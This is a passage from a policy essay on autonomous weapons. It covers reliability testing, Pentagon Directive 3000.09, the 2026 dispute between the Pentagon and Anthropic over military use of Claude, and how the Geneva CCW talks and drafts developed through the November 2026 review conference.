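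Arkin also compares real soldiers with machines that don't exist yet. The machines might turn out to be better, and it would be wrong to rule them out without regard to their record, unless one accepts the objection that killing requires acting for the right reasons. But showing that they are better would take evidence. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 attacks without an error to show that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 1,000 attacks. Those attacks would have to take place in conditions like those of the next war, and the army would have to find out whom each one hit.

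### American policy and Anthropic's refusal

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, so the directive doesn't require a person to approve each target.

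The 2023 version of the directive requires developers to test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and to test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from that review, including supervised ones that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. The directive sets no limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, and because it is department policy, the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

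In February 2026 the question of reliability led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered current frontier models too unreliable to run such weapons, though he wrote that the weapons might prove critical to national defence. He said that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to improve the models' reliability.

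A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but wouldn't let a company dictate its operational decisions. When Anthropic held to its exceptions, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Both sides had a point about who should decide. An elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights, but Anthropic knew more about how its models fail. According to Sparrow, a maker who discloses a product's limits passes the responsibility to the buyer. Anthropic could have warned the army and sold it the models anyway. The army would then have accepted the risk, but the weapon would have been no more reliable.

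### Positions in the Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Decisions there require consensus, so any of the convention's 128 member states can block one.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. In a working paper of August 2026, it calls for a ban on those that target people and would restrict the others to objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). These include tanks but not houses, which become military objectives only because of how fighters use them. Under this restriction, a network would not have to make some of the judgements it is least likely to get right, such as whether the man with the tripod is a fighter.

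Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules at the November conference, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such rules or were open to negotiating them. Many argue that the existing laws of war assume that humans make decisions about targets. Russia argues that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms.

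Russia is right that the existing rules apply whatever the technology. An army can't lawfully use a weapon that hits people at random, whether or not it contains a neural network. But those rules lack detail about networks, such as how an army should establish what a weapon will do on unfamiliar ground, or when retraining makes an earlier legal review out of date. A treaty could supply that detail, though the drafts so far include only some of it.

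### What the drafts say

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft dated 18 December from a group of government experts, would prohibit using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. In effect, this is a rule about generalisation. Under the draft, states should also ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control" by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly by learning during use, and states should work against bias in data sets and automation bias.

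Under the draft, responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", and people and states remain accountable throughout a weapon's life. This rules out the machine, Sparrow's third candidate, but doesn't choose between the other two. The draft does require a responsible chain of command, so there must at least be a commander who can be questioned.

By August 2026 the draft was stricter. Paragraph 39(c) required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC defended as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The experts adopted their final report on the night of 4 September without those words. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes their removal to changes that Russia, the United States and others insisted on. The final report also omitted the draft's references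 to ethics and to design and development, but kept the statement that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

The experts dropped both explainability and reliability from the report. Dropping only explainability would have been defensible, since good tests can justify relying on a system that nobody can explain. A commander still can't lawfully make an indiscriminate attack, so in practice she needs some evidence of what the weapon will do. But the report no longer specifies what kind of evidence her army should get, and a network's makers could meet a vague duty with a small test in easy conditions.

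Governments interpret even the words that remained in the report differently. Just before its adoption, Turkey said that "control" and "human judgment" set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Turkey also said that nothing in the report should oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Without those, other states would have little chance of checking a claim about how a network behaves.

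The chair explained the definition more precisely. A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended. The definition covers a weapon sent to find any tank in a valley if the weapon decides which objects are tanks, but not one sent against a particular formation that its users have identified. So the definition starts to apply roughly where a network's judgement begins to replace a person's.

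### The conference of November 2026

The convention's review conference, which ended on 21 November, had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Early in the week a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank over the last night. Løvold works for a group that favours a treaty, but the account is detailed. The protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still called for negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

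The states therefore agreed that the experts will draft an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Only afterwards will the states decide whether it will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward", JURIST reports. It is the first time the group has had a mandate to draft a complete instrument. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Because both the drafting and the final decision require consensus, Russia or the United States can still block a binding text at either stage.

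Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments did this when they agreed the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks within the convention had disappointed them. Such treaties bind only the states that join, and neither Russia nor the United States has joined either of these.
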